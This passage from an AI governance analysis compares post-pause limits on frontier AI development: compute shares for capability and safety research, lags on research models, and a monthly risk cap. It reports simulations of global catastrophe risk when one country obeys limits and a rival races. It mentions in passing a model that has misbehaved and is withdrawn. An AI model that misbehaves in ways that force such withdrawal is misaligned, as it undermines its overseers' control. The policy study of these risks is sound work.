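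Neither option is strong enough after a long build-up of compute. After a five-year pause, the 5% share lengthens the dash from one month to only 2.9 months, as the table shows. By Gan's equations, the nine-month lag would lengthen it to 2.4 months, because the old models would still have a thousand times as much compute. The group recommends choosing one option, but even both together would give less than seven months.

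The agency should therefore limit the amount of compute used for capability research, as well as the share. If companies could use no more compute for this research than on the day the pause began, the same progress would take 32 months, however long the pause had lasted. A cap on chips during the pause would make this limit much easier to enforce, since companies would have less idle compute to misuse.

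The AI Futures Project still prefers its monthly risk cap. Fixed shares gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas a risk cap slows companies down when the danger is greatest. It also rewards precautions other than delay, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved or choosing a design whose reasoning people can read. But companies would press the outside assessors for low estimates, and because the estimates depend on judgment, a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The group concedes that a badly designed cap could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game.

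### A limit that only one side obeys

A risk cap can be worse than no limit if the rival ignores it. In Gan's simulations, a cap lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% when there is no follower, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing. The next table shows results for several policies the leader might adopt alone.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower |
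|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points |
| Obeys a monthly risk cap | 97% | 47 points |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36 points |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, up to 25% | 57% | 16 points |
| Gives 5% to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 31 points |

The cap does harm because it has little effect early on, when the hazard is low, and slows the leader near the end, when its systems are very capable. The follower, which has no cap and learns about safety half as fast, almost catches up during those months, so two highly dangerous programmes then run at the same time. In the full-speed race, the leader finishes while the follower is still well behind, and Gan assumes that this ends the danger from both.

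The lag on research models fails for the same reason. The 5% share does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period and gives safety research five times its usual compute. Gaining time early is therefore an advantage of fixed shares when a rival is racing, although the AI Futures Project counts it against them.

If the follower's programme instead continues after the leader finishes, the global risk is 99% both in the race and with the cap, and even the 5% share lowers it only to 86%.

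The limits after a restart should therefore bind both countries from the same day, and the agreement should specify what happens to those limits if one country stops complying. The other country would have good reason to drop the risk cap and the lag on research models quickly. It could keep the larger share of compute for safety research, which takes compute only from customers and does not slow the country down.
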